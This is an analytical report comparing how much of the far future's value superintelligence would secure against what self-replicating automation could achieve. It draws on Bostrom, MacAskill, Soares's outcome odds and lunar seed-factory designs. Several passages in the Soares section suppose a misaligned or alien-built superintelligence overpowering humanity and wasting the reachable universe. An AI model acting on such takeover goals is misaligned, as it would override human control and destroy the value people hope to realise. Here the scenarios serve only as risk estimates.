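# How much of the long-run future's value depends on superintelligence, and how much ordinary automation could secure

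## What is being compared, and how is the value of a long-run future measured?

A superintelligence is a mind, most likely an artificial one, that would far outdo the best human minds at nearly everything. Some writers on the far future think a civilisation that never built one would lose almost all the value its future could have held. Others expect that machines that copy themselves, mine other planets and run factories unattended would deliver most of that value without superintelligence.

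How much the two sides actually disagree depends on what each counts as superintelligence and what total each uses when it describes a share of the future's value.

### Superintelligence and ordinary automation

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, measured against the best individual in each domain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains. He left open what a superintelligence is made of (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although both can do things that no individual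 can, neither is an intellect, and a single brain outperforms them at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

That exclusion matters because a civilisation without superintelligence would still have scientists, perhaps a million times as many as today. The 2014 book draws the boundary less clearly. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster; a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects and improves as more join or as they organise better; and a quality superintelligence, which manages intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. A big enough and well enough organised society might count as the collective kind. The 1998 rule is more useful for this comparison because, without it, a future could acquire superintelligence simply by having more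 people.

Ordinary automation means machines that do physical work and bounded mental work without surpassing the best humans in virtually all fields. It includes a chess program that beats every grandmaster and the control software of a chemical plant. It would also include a machine or factory that makes working copies of itself from raw materials and energy, provided that whatever directs it stays within the same limit. Even a large collection of programs, each superhuman in its own field, is ordinary automation as long as the best people are still better in some wide fields. How many fields machines must lead before "virtually all" applies is a matter of judgement.

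Writers often fail to separate superintelligence from the technologies it is expected to invent. The online post *the future will be weirder than that*, which criticizes how animal advocates think about AI, treats only two futures as plausible. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI brings Dyson spheres (swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light), molecular nanotechnology, digital minds and von Neumann probes (spacecraft that replicate themselves). A self-replicating probe need not be more intelligent than the engineers who designed it, though designing one may well take more than human engineers. A large part of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether these technologies and superintelligence can only arrive together.

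### Three futures without superintelligence

The phrase "without superintelligence" fits at least three quite different futures, each of which adds something to the one before.

In the narrow-machine future, people keep the bodies and brains they have now, and ordinary automation does the rest of the work. They may be very rich and live a long time. But all open-ended thinking happens in biological brains at biological speed, and people can live near another star only if they travel there or are born there.

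The digital-minds future adds minds that run on computers, none of them cleverer than people. The standard example is an emulation of a particular human brain. *Superintelligence 5* lists other advantages that Bostrom expects digital minds to have: components ten million times faster than neurons, signals that travel about two million times faster, copying at will, and, for some designs, shared memories. A digital person of average ability who ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. She would be a speed superintelligence under the 2014 scheme, but it is arguable whether she would be "smarter" than anyone under the 1998 wording. Fast digital minds are therefore a borderline case, and an argument that relies on them needs to state how fast they run. The same guide reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce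 the others. If he is right, a population of very fast human-level minds would eventually create cleverer ones unless it chose not to.

The enhancement future adds a gradual rise in human intelligence, for example through genetic selection or implants. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not depend on what the intellect is made of, so a lineage of people who keep getting smarter will eventually be superintelligent without any AI. This future therefore belongs in the comparison only if enhancement levels off before that point. Some people who want humanity never to build superintelligence may have only AI in mind and may welcome people who raise their own intelligence without limit, while others may mean to exclude any superintelligent intellect. Their estimates of what would be lost should differ by the value of everything that superintelligent humans would have achieved.

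Writers often don't make clear which of these they mean. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to define superintelligence precisely, reasonably, since his argument does not depend on a precise definition. He also notes an ambiguity in the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. The treaty they propose has no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. On that reading, the enhancement future is a stage on the way to superintelligence, which the ban only postpones. Postponing superintelligence loses whatever becomes unattainable in the meantime, while giving it up for ever loses everything it would have added in all the time afterwards. That second loss could be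 much larger, or very small if ordinary automation can provide most of the same value.

### Why the future seems to hold so much, and why writers measure it as a share

The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and the smallest of them will burn for trillions of years. Billions of other galaxies lie in the reachable universe, the region that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach despite cosmic expansion.

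Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated how many lives this abundance could support. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. For biological humans spread through the accessible universe, he gave a lower bound of 10^34 life-years, and for minds running on computers, a lower bound of 10^54. These figures depend on a series of engineering assumptions, and nobody should read them as forecasts. But the gaps between them are so wide that a thousandfold error would barely affect the comparison.

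If we take the figures at face value and measure value in life-years, a civilisation that flourished on Earth for a billion years and never left would realise one part in 10^16 of the value its descendants could have had by settling other stars. By the same measure, a narrow-machine future would have 10^20 times less value than the digital one, even if its people settled every star they could reach. The second comparison assumes that a year of digital life is worth as much as a year of biological life, which many people doubt. It also assumes computers far beyond today's, which a civilisation limited to human inventors might never build. Still, the difference is large enough to consider the three futures separately, because an argument that ordinary automation could secure most of the value might hold for the digital-minds future and fail completely for the narrow-machine one.

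Nobody knows what a unit of value would be, so people often compare futures with each other. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) measures them against a "best feasible future". This is the future humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of our expectations. He calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value, and mostly-great if it has at least 50%.

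Stating a future's value as a share of the best feasible value makes it possible to compare the gain from making survival more likely with the gain from making the future better. MacAskill supposes, for illustration, an 80% chance that humanity survives this century and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if it does. Removing all risk to survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add the missing 90% with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. He does not claim that improving the future is 36 times as urgent, because it may be much harder to make progress on.

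This measure depends on what one thinks could happen. Someone certain that nobody will ever build superintelligence would have to define the best feasible future as one without it, so the best future without superintelligence would score close to 100% by construction. To make the comparison meaningful, every future has to be scored against the same one, the best that could feasibly be reached with superintelligence allowed. MacAskill himself says we have almost no idea what that future would look like.

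A low score measures the size of the missed opportunity, but it can also mislead readers into picturing a barren or hollow future, which Moorhouse has warned against. Our own world, with all its harms removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible future. Yet the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have achieved and enjoyed so far. The 2013 figures support his point. One millionth of 10^34 life-years is 10^28, ten billion times what Earth could hold over a billion years. If superintelligence turned out to raise the ceiling a millionfold, the share of every future without it would drop a millionfold, but nobody living in those futures would be any worse off.

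Measuring by shares of the long-run future also means counting people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Leaving them out can change the answer a lot. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the standpoint of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, thanks to better medicine. If x is the chance that launching it at once kills everybody, launching raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, that is, for any risk below about 97%. This calculation counts only the lifespans of people alive today, not anything that might be gained from settling space. Bostrom leaves for later work what he calls the impersonal standpoint, which gives weight to possible future generations. Arguments about whether most of the future's value depends on superintelligence take that standpoint, so the 97% result does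 not carry over to them.

### A working formula

A rough formula helps to keep the separate disagreements separate. It is a bookkeeping device made up for this purpose and does not come from any of the works cited:

share of achievable value = share of resources secured × relative value per unit of resource × chance of keeping control

The share of resources secured is the matter and energy the civilisation uses, as a fraction of what the best feasible future would use. Relative value per unit of resource compares how much good each civilisation gets from the same amount of matter and energy. The chance of keeping control is the probability that the civilisation neither dies out nor loses its resources to someone else.

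Suppose that a civilisation with ordinary machines secures half the resources, gets 1% of the possible value from each unit, and has an 80% chance of keeping control. The result is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.004, or 0.4%. These inputs are not estimates, but the example shows where a change would matter. Securing all the resources would double the result to 0.8%, and making control certain would instead raise it to 0.5%. Doing both would raise it only to 1%, because each unit would still yield 1% of what it could. If each unit yielded 90% and the other inputs stayed at their original values, the result would be 36%.

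The share of resources used can matter far more than the value each unit yields. If ordinary machines never got beyond the Solar System, while the best feasible future used a billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, the machines' share of resources would be about one part in 10^20. The value they secured would then be a negligible fraction of the best feasible total, whether each unit yielded 1% or 90% of its potential.

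The middle factor is an average, and very different civilisations can have the same average. A civilisation that does everything at 1% of the possible value scores 0.01. So does one that devotes 1% of its resources to the best possible use and wastes the other 99%. To raise its score, the first civilisation has to find out what the better use is. In the second, somebody already knows, and has to persuade the rest or trade with them.

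The formula simplifies in other ways too:

- It multiplies averages as though the factors were independent. Imagine that half the time a civilisation spreads everywhere and is perfectly safe, and half the time it secures nothing and has a 60% chance of lasting. The averages are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4, though the true figure is 0.5. This is a small error next to the uncertainty about value per unit.
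- It counts everything after a loss of control as worth nothing. That can matter more. In the example there is a 20% chance of losing control, and if whoever took over made a future worth 5% of the best, that chance alone would contribute 1%, more than twice the 0.4% from keeping control.
- The multiplication holds only on a linear view, on which twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. On a bounded view, where value approaches a ceiling, half the resources might already be enough for nearly all of it.

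### Losing the future without dying out

The idea that a civilisation could survive and still lose most of its future predates the debate about superintelligence. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or to ruin, drastically and for ever, its chances of a good future. Under the second half of this definition, a catastrophe can count as existential even if nobody dies.

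He sorted existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, by which he meant productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses without recovering, collapses repeatedly, or levels off. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them.

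The levelling-off case is the one relevant to giving up superintelligence. If ten billion people lived in health and peace on Earth for as long as it stayed habitable, but never came near the technology they could have had, Bostrom's scheme would count this as an existential catastrophe, even though no generation would notice anything wrong. This judgement rests entirely on the comparison with what could have been, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that only people who actually exist have a claim on us.

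A civilisation that renounced superintelligence would not necessarily be stagnant in this sense. Bostrom defined maturity in terms of productivity and control over nature, without reference to minds. If ordinary automation could eventually achieve nearly as much of both as superintelligence, the civilisation would be mature and so not stagnant. It might still count as a flawed realisation if its people never worked out what to do with that capacity. In the formula, stagnation mostly corresponds to a low share of resources and flawed realisation to a low value per unit, though a lack of technology can lower both.

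MacAskill uses the term existential catastrophe differently from Bostrom, for a near-total loss of value this century. His illustrations include worlds that survive but realise only 1% of the best feasible value, which he classes as survival with poor flourishing. Bostrom's definition could count the same worlds as existential catastrophes if the other 99% was permanently out of reach. Two writers may therefore agree on every fact about a world that permanently loses superintelligence, even if one calls the loss an existential catastrophe and the other says the world survived.

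## Why do some writers hold that most of the value would be lost?

Even people who want to halt AI development today rarely want a permanent halt. In January 2024, a contributor writing as H.F. posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, asking why humanity could not settle for a future with no AI much beyond today's, no uploaded minds, and lives of about a hundred years. H.F. reported that most of the effective altruists they had talked to thought such a future would be suboptimal or best avoided. H.F. later dropped the idea as unrealistic, without saying that the future itself would be bad. The word "suboptimal" could describe a future that lost a tenth of its value or nearly all of it.

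Nate Soares's 2022 essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* is the fullest attempt to say how much would be lost. Rob Bensinger expanded it from a shorter draft and from conversations with Soares. Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably turn the reachable universe into a wasteland, but that never building it would also be a catastrophic mistake.

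### Seven classes of outcome and four scenarios

Bensinger asked Soares to sort possible futures into seven classes:

- Strong Utopia: the future realises at least 95% of its potential value.
- Weak Utopia: it falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run splendid civilisations of merely human minds, whose lives have better safeguards and far fewer pointless misfortunes than ours.
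- Pretty Good: it is worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as using those computers to run lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious Meh: it is worse again, though no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh: its value lies in the same range, but it contains little or no experience. An AI might, for instance, have turned all matter into tiny molecular shapes.
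- Weak Dystopia: it is worse than an empty universe.
- Strong Dystopia: it is about as bad as physics allows.

Only the boundary of Strong Utopia is a percentage. The other boundaries are comparisons with an example or with there being nothing at all, so we can't tell from them what share of the potential value a future in a given class would have.

Soares then gives odds for the seven classes in each of four scenarios. In the best one, humanity fully solves the problem of aligning superintelligence, which means aiming it at what people would ideally want, and he is almost certain that the result is Strong Utopia. In the "unboosted humans" scenario, people carry on indefinitely without advanced AI or any radical boost to their own intelligence. In the alien scenario, a species that has aligned its own superintelligence arrives tomorrow and arranges everything to suit its goals. In the last,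 humans build a misaligned superintelligence, and he gives odds of 9 to 1 that the result is Unconscious Meh rather than Conscious Meh.

One reader complained that superintelligence goes well by definition in the best scenario. Bensinger replied that the scenario was useful as a baseline. It is fine as a baseline, but it means the essay mainly compares never building superintelligence with building it and having everything go right. Anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence would also need to weigh the misaligned scenario.

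The unboosted scenario is also artificial. Soares doesn't believe that people would really go without superintelligence forever, and if they did, he would suspect that a permanent dictatorship had forbidden it. To set this aside, he imagines that our world is a simulation whose operators keep blocking the technology. His odds therefore leave out any harm from enforcing a real ban for millions of years. The scenario excludes radically enhanced humans as well as AI but, as Bensinger understands it, allows uploaded minds, so it comes closest to the digital-minds future described earlier. Bensinger doubted that the odds would be as good as Soares gave if nobody could be uploaded, which suggests that the narrow-machine future would do worse.

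### From odds to percentages

For unboosted humans, Soares gives odds of 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 : ~0, from Strong Utopia down to Strong Dystopia, where "~0" means a chance above zero but below 0.5%. The odds add up to 33, so the chance of Weak Utopia or better is 6/33, or about 18%. The most likely single class is Unconscious Meh, at 42%.

He gives a second set of odds, 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0, for the case in which people stay in control of the reachable universe. These add up to 73, so the chance of Weak Utopia or better is 60/73, or about 82%.

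The 18% and 82% figures differ because different parties end up in charge. Soares puts the odds at 4 to 1 that aliens, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence. He guesses that a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so he splits the 80% into roughly 50% for aliens and 30% for alien-built AI. The table weights his odds accordingly, using the misaligned-AI odds for alien-built AI.

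| Outcome | People keep control (weight 0.2) | Aliens take over (weight 0.5) | Alien-built AI takes over (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 13.7% | 1.1% | ~0 | 3.3% |
| Weak Utopia | 68.5% | 1.1% | ~0 | 14.2% |
| Pretty Good | 2.7% | 43.5% | ~0 | 22.3% |
| Conscious Meh | 6.8% | 21.7% | 10% | 15.2% |
| Unconscious Meh | 6.8% | 27.2% | 90% | 42.0% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1.4% | 5.4% | ~0 | 3.0% |
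| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

For Weak Utopia or better, the sum is 0.2 × 82% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × ~0, or about 17.5%. Bensinger rounded the published odds to whole numbers, so they show 18%.

Soares calls these figures rough, unstable and off the cuff, and says he would probably find some of them inconsistent if he thought for longer. They aren't based on a model or data, so the 18% is not a measurement. They are still useful for seeing which of his beliefs matter most. Almost all of the 18% comes from the one chance in five that people keep control. If that chance were 50% and his other estimates stayed the same, the 18% would become about 42%, and at 90% it would become about 74%.

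### Can a future be a utopia and still lose nearly everything?

Soares also guesses that giving up superintelligence altogether would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than one with fully aligned superintelligence. This guess seems hard to reconcile with an 82% chance of some kind of utopia for people who keep control.

Most of the conflict goes away because Weak Utopia covers a wide range of outcomes. Its upper limit is just under 95% of the potential value. Its lower limit is a universe full of splendid human civilisations, and the share this represents depends on how much better the best possible use of the same matter and energy would be. If the best use is twice as good, Weak Utopia starts at 50%. If it is a thousand times as good, Weak Utopia starts at 0.1%, so a future that lost 99.9% of the potential value could still qualify. Soares seems to have something closer to the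 second case in mind, since he thinks limiting human intelligence closes off most of the possibilities worth exploring.

The width of Weak Utopia doesn't remove the tension completely. The same odds give people who keep control 10 chances in 73 of a Strong Utopia, which by definition realises at least 95% of the value. Even if every other outcome were worth nothing, the average share would be 10/73 × 0.95, or about 13%. On average, then, going without superintelligence would make the future at most about eight times worse for people who keep control. With the risk of takeover included, the average is at least 1/33 × 0.95, or about 3%, which makes the future at most about 35 times worse. "Orders of magnitude" normally suggests a factor of a hundred or more. (This arithmetic counts a Weak Dystopia as zero, and a sufficiently terrible one would lower the average.)

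One way to resolve this is to read the phrase as describing the most likely outcome rather than the average. If people keep control, the probability of Weak Utopia is more than two thirds, and it may well be worth a thousandth of the best outcome. This reading would fit Bensinger's hunch, in a reply to a reader, that a civilisation able to capture even 1% of the value would probably capture much more, so that few futures fall in between. The other possibility is that the 14% for Strong Utopia is higher than Soares believes. For the average loss to be a hundredfold, that chance would have to be around 1% or lower.

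The argument relies heavily on one number that Soares estimated by feel, which is uncomfortable. That number also depends on the theory of value. One reader of the essay put the chance of Strong Utopia below 1% in every scenario if value grows with resources without limit. If value levels off soon enough, the reader put the chance above 10% even if humanity builds the default, unaligned kind of superintelligence.

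Soares's odds also imply a limit on how much risk a civilisation should take to avoid missing out on superintelligence. If a misaligned superintelligence produces nothing of value, an attempt to build an aligned one would be worse than never trying when its chance of success is below about 3%. Soares wants people to build superintelligence, but only once they know how to align it.

### What superintelligence is supposed to contribute

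Soares has several separate reasons for thinking that superintelligence matters so much, and they bear on different factors of the working formula.

His argument from defence concerns the chance of keeping control. People can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, and he doesn't see how they could match minds that attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. This argument lowers his figure from 82% to 18%, but it applies only if there is an opponent with superintelligence. He thinks people left to themselves would probably do fine, and he calls this much less cynical than the view he usually hears, that humans left alone tend to create dystopias or kill themselves.

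Soares's argument from invention mostly concerns the share of resources secured, because a civilisation can't use other stars until somebody has designed the ships and factories. It also affects the other two factors, since better computers can support more life with the same energy and better weapons help in a war. He treats intelligence as a general problem-solver, and more of it can decide whether people find a solution quickly or never. Even so, he expects people of present-day intelligence to capture a great many stars eventually, as long as dissatisfied groups are free to leave and try other ways of organising themselves. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that society gets stuck in a bad state and never makes much use of the stars. He takes some comfort in thinking that terrible societies tend to be bad at expanding, because those that suppress open debate usually cripple their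 science too.

A reader thought that even this underestimated what people could do. Over a million years, the reader argued, each generation could be slightly more intelligent than the last, and technology would reach its physical limits long before any aliens arrived. Bensinger answered that people would hit the limits of what they can understand and build much sooner than that, and that those limits are far below what a brain the size of Jupiter could invent. They disagree partly because the reader's argument relies on rising intelligence, while Bensinger takes the scenario to rule out drastic improvements in how well any individual reasons.

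Deciding what the future should be like affects the relative value per unit of resource. Soares thinks this is a subtle problem that humanity would solve better with reliable superintelligent help. He doesn't think the AI would have to make all the decisions, and finds it plausible that an aligned one would set some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to people. He also allows that people could do a decent amount of this work without superintelligence if an absurdly large number of them collaborated in just the right way and were willing to go very slowly. The 14% chance of Strong Utopia presumably reflects civilisations that manage to do this.

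A further reason, separate from the need for good advice, is that Soares values the best future partly for the new kinds of minds that humanity could build, become or befriend. If only superintelligent minds can live the best lives, a civilisation without superintelligence loses those lives even if it knows exactly what it is missing. This too lowers the value per unit, and ordinary automation can do little about it. How much it matters is unclear, even to Soares, who isn't sure that a mind running on the whole output of a star would be a better use of the energy than a civilisation of flourishing people. The more the best future consists of minds of roughly human size, the more of it people could achieve without building anything cleverer than themselves.

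### The argument from stagnation

*Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion by a very different route. (Longtermists are people who think we have a strong moral duty to make the far future go well.) Its author claims that without advanced AI, technology would stagnate permanently. In the author's scenario, humanity lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as now, and never reaches the stars before a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. The author gives 10^-9 as a rough figure for the fraction of the possible value that this future would achieve.

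That figure is generous, because eight billion people living for 100,000 years comes to 8 × 10^14 years of life, which is less than one part in 10^19 of Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans. The difference hardly affects the argument. If humanity would have realised half of the possible value with AI, losing all but a billionth of that half is practically the same as losing all of it. The author therefore classes permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, comparable to extinction. This follows on a linear view, provided that a civilisation without advanced AI would never leave Earth.

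The essay gives three reasons for this premise. AI could speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia. Managing other dangers, such as engineered diseases, asteroids and ecological collapse, may require prediction and coordination far beyond what people can do unassisted. Running self-replicating probes, making other planets habitable and governing societies spread across interstellar distances would almost certainly require autonomous, intelligent agents. The essay claims that without AI a good future would become so unlikely as to be "practically infeasible", though it doesn't claim that a good future needs all of these things.

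The first consideration shows only that progress would be slow. The people in the scenario have 100,000 years, which is enough for twenty successive projects of 5,000 years each. Slow progress would lose most of the value only if a catastrophe came first or the work were too hard for people ever to finish. One of the other dangers might cause such a catastrophe, but not all of them are beyond human ability. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and measurably changed its orbit, with nothing like advanced AI. Supervolcanoes and engineered diseases look harder to deal with, but the author says only that we "may" need more than human intelligence for them.

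The argument about probes is the strongest of the three. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so nobody on Earth could steer a probe there in real time, and it would have to operate on its own. But it wouldn't need to be more intelligent than the best people to do that. A human crew, an emulated engineer or very good control software might be enough.

"Practically infeasible" is a much stronger claim than "significantly less likely". Suppose again that humanity would realise half of the possible value with AI, and that without it there is a 5% chance of getting to the same place by a slower route. The expected share is then 2.5%, which is 25 million times the author's figure for stagnation but still a loss of 95% of what AI would have provided, so the comparison with extinction holds. At a 50% chance it doesn't, because half of that value would remain. The essay's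 argument therefore doesn't require success without AI to be practically infeasible. It does require success to be unlikely, but the considerations its author gives mostly show that it would be slow and difficult.

The essay's definition of "advanced AI" is also a problem, because it includes systems far short of superintelligence. The term covers, at minimum, systems that can act as agents, make plans and understand their own strategic position. A system could do all this and still be much worse than the best people at science, politics and most other things, in which case it would count as ordinary automation under the definition used in this report. An emulated person would arguably meet the essay's definition too. So even if a civilisation with no advanced AI would stagnate, one that built capable planning machines but stopped well short of superintelligence might not. If settling space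 takes autonomous agents of roughly this kind, ordinary automation could do it.

The two essays disagree about what people could achieve on their own. Soares expects people who are left alone, and free to move on, to spread to the stars eventually. He thinks the loss would come mainly from who controls the resources and how well they are used. The 2025 essay predicts that people would never leave Earth. Good evidence that self-replicating machines could settle other stars without superintelligence would remove the main premise of its argument from stagnation but leave most of Soares's case intact. His case would be weakened much more if the best use of a star turned out to be only slightly better than a decent one.

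## How much could self-replicating machines mine and build without superintelligence?

The Solar System holds billions of times more material than people can reach on Earth. Nobody could ship out enough machinery to use it, so the machines would have to build copies of themselves there. Engineers have worked on this problem since shortly after the Second World War, and their designs are detailed enough to show how intelligent the machines would have to be and what would stop them from replicating.

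### A machine can copy itself without understanding itself

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on how a machine could reproduce. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, lists the usual reasons for thinking it impossible. One is that an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line, so perhaps machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Another is that a machine that copies itself seems to need a description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

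Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description twice. Suppose a machine has a constructor A, which builds whatever a stored description specifies, a copier B, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller C, which runs A, then B, and puts the new description into the new machine. Write D(X) for the description of X. Then:

A + B + C + D(A + B + C) → two copies of A + B + C + D(A + B + C)

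The description covers only A, B and C. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier treats it as a length of tape.

Von Neumann imagined such a machine surrounded by spare parts. It picks up a part, compares it with the one the tape calls for, and either attaches it or throws it back. The machine doesn't need to understand what it is building. He later made the argument rigorous using an infinite checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this board could carry out any computation and construct other patterns, including a copy of itself.

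The proof assumes a supply of parts. A real replicator has to mine its materials, refine them and shape them into parts. The share of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without outside supply is called its closure.

Living things prove that a replicator can run without intelligence. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) lists the gut bacterium *E. coli*, at 5 × 10^-16 kg, and the smallest acorn, at about a gram, and describes an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. These examples don't prove that designing a replicator takes no intelligence. Evolution needed billions of years to produce bacteria and oaks, and an engineer has to find a design that works on bare rock in a vacuum.

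### NASA's lunar seed factory

The 1980 study group proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon, a design summarised in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Paving robots melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it. A chemical plant extracts the useful elements with acid, workshops turn them into parts, and assembly robots build the parts into machines under a roof of solar cells. The seed is 120 metres across, draws 1.7 megawatts and copies itself in a year. After ten years of doubling, it would be about a thousand times larger and have as much power as a large power station supplies.

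The group assumed a mass of 100 tonnes because it looked feasible to launch and matched earlier studies, and assumed a year for similar reasons. An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), examines whether the factory could make parts fast enough. If the average part weighs 100 grams, the seed contains about a million parts, and a single casting robot has about 30 seconds to make the mould for each. The group thought this feasible, and judged that four processes (plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining) could replace most of the 300 or so used in industry.

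However, no parts list existed, and compiling and checking one would have taken tens of thousands of hours. According to the appendix, a rigorous demonstration of parts closure was beyond the scope of the study. The appendix instead gives a plausibility argument: most machines consist of the same bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and the workshop could make all of those.

Earlier studies had assumed closure of 90 to 96%, but the NASA group aimed for 100% closure of materials, parts and energy. On paper, it reached 100% only for materials, by designing out exotic elements. Its design includes a chip plant estimated at 7 tonnes. The most advanced chip-making machines now weigh more than the whole seed, so the factory would have to use much cruder chips. The group did not require closure of information, because people on Earth could send instructions.

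The design requires only modest machine intelligence. A central computer could run everything or handle the routine work while people supervised. Workers could also steer the robots remotely from Earth or live at the factory. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concentrated on full autonomy because it was the hardest case technically. As evidence that industry was moving toward it, they described an Ingersoll-Rand parts factory where three operators and a supervisor did work that would otherwise have taken about 30 people. Even their autonomous factory needed only to do what skilled workers and managers already did.

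### Starting with less than a replicator

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed a cheaper start. The first machines, about 8 tonnes of equipment, would be too few and too simple to copy themselves. They would instead use poor alloys to make a second generation that was cruder and two and a half times as heavy. Metzger and colleagues compare this to restarting industry with machines from the 1700s and working back up to the present within a few decades, with the advantage that the technology has already been invented.

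Earth would supply the electronics at first. Lunar industry would make 90% of its own in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. In the spreadsheet model, landing 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years produces 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes produces 40,000 tonnes of industry and as many as 100,000 robots. These masses don't account for the cost of developing the technology or paying the people on Earth who operate the machines.

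The model is most sensitive to how fast machines can make parts. The 3D printers on sale at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour, and at that speed a generation of machines could take up to ten years to build the next. The main case uses a rate of up to 0.5 kg an hour, and the paper suggests that casting parts in printed moulds could reach 1 kg. Sunlight matters nearly as much, since cutting the time in sunlight from 70% to 40% reduced growth by more than a factor of ten.

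Metzger and colleagues describe the robots' intelligence using a scale from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Insect-level robots follow fixed responses, lizard-level ones recognise objects by their function, mouse-level ones learn from success and failure, monkey-level ones keep a model of the world and of other agents, and human-level ones reason abstractly. People would operate the first robots from Earth, working in a simulated copy of the site to cope with the 2.5-second delay. Metzger and colleagues say that only mouse-level intelligence is necessary by the end of this phase, although their table describes the sixth generation as monkey-like. They reserve human-level robots for later jobs such as building a laboratory on Pluto, where signals from Earth take hours to arrive.

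The animal labels probably understate how capable the robots must be. The same paper predicts that robots will build lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as easily as human workers do. Neither a mouse nor a monkey could do that. But the scale stops at human level, and nothing in the proposal requires more than that.

In the paper's scenario, the industry's energy use triples every year once it is self-sufficient. It overtakes US energy use after 11 years, reaches a million times the US level after 12 more, and a billion times after another decade. Even then, it would equal only about one part in 120,000 of the Sun's output.

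### Sixty-two doublings

Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kg. Turning the whole planet into factories, starting from a 100-tonne (10^5 kg) seed, would mean multiplying the seed's mass by 3.3 × 10^18, which is about 62 doublings. That would take about 62 years at one doubling a year, or 620 years at one per decade.

Much slower machines would still finish early on the scale of the long-run future. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a 500-tonne self-replicating probe that Freitas designed in 1980, which needed only basic AI. It would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would accumulate its fusion fuel so slowly. Growing from one probe to the mass of Mercury would take 60 doublings, or 30,000 years, which is 0.003% of the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable.

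The mass of the seed and the usable share of the planet hardly change how long this takes. A seed a thousand times heavier needs ten fewer doublings, and using only half of the planet takes one fewer. For most of the period, very little would seem to happen. Halfway through, after 31 annual doublings, the factories would weigh about 200 billion tonnes, less than a billionth of Mercury's mass.

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a different version of this project. They proposed turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors to power the launch of probes to other galaxies, and calculated that this would take 31 years and 85 days. It is easy to see roughly where that figure comes from, though it seems far too precise.

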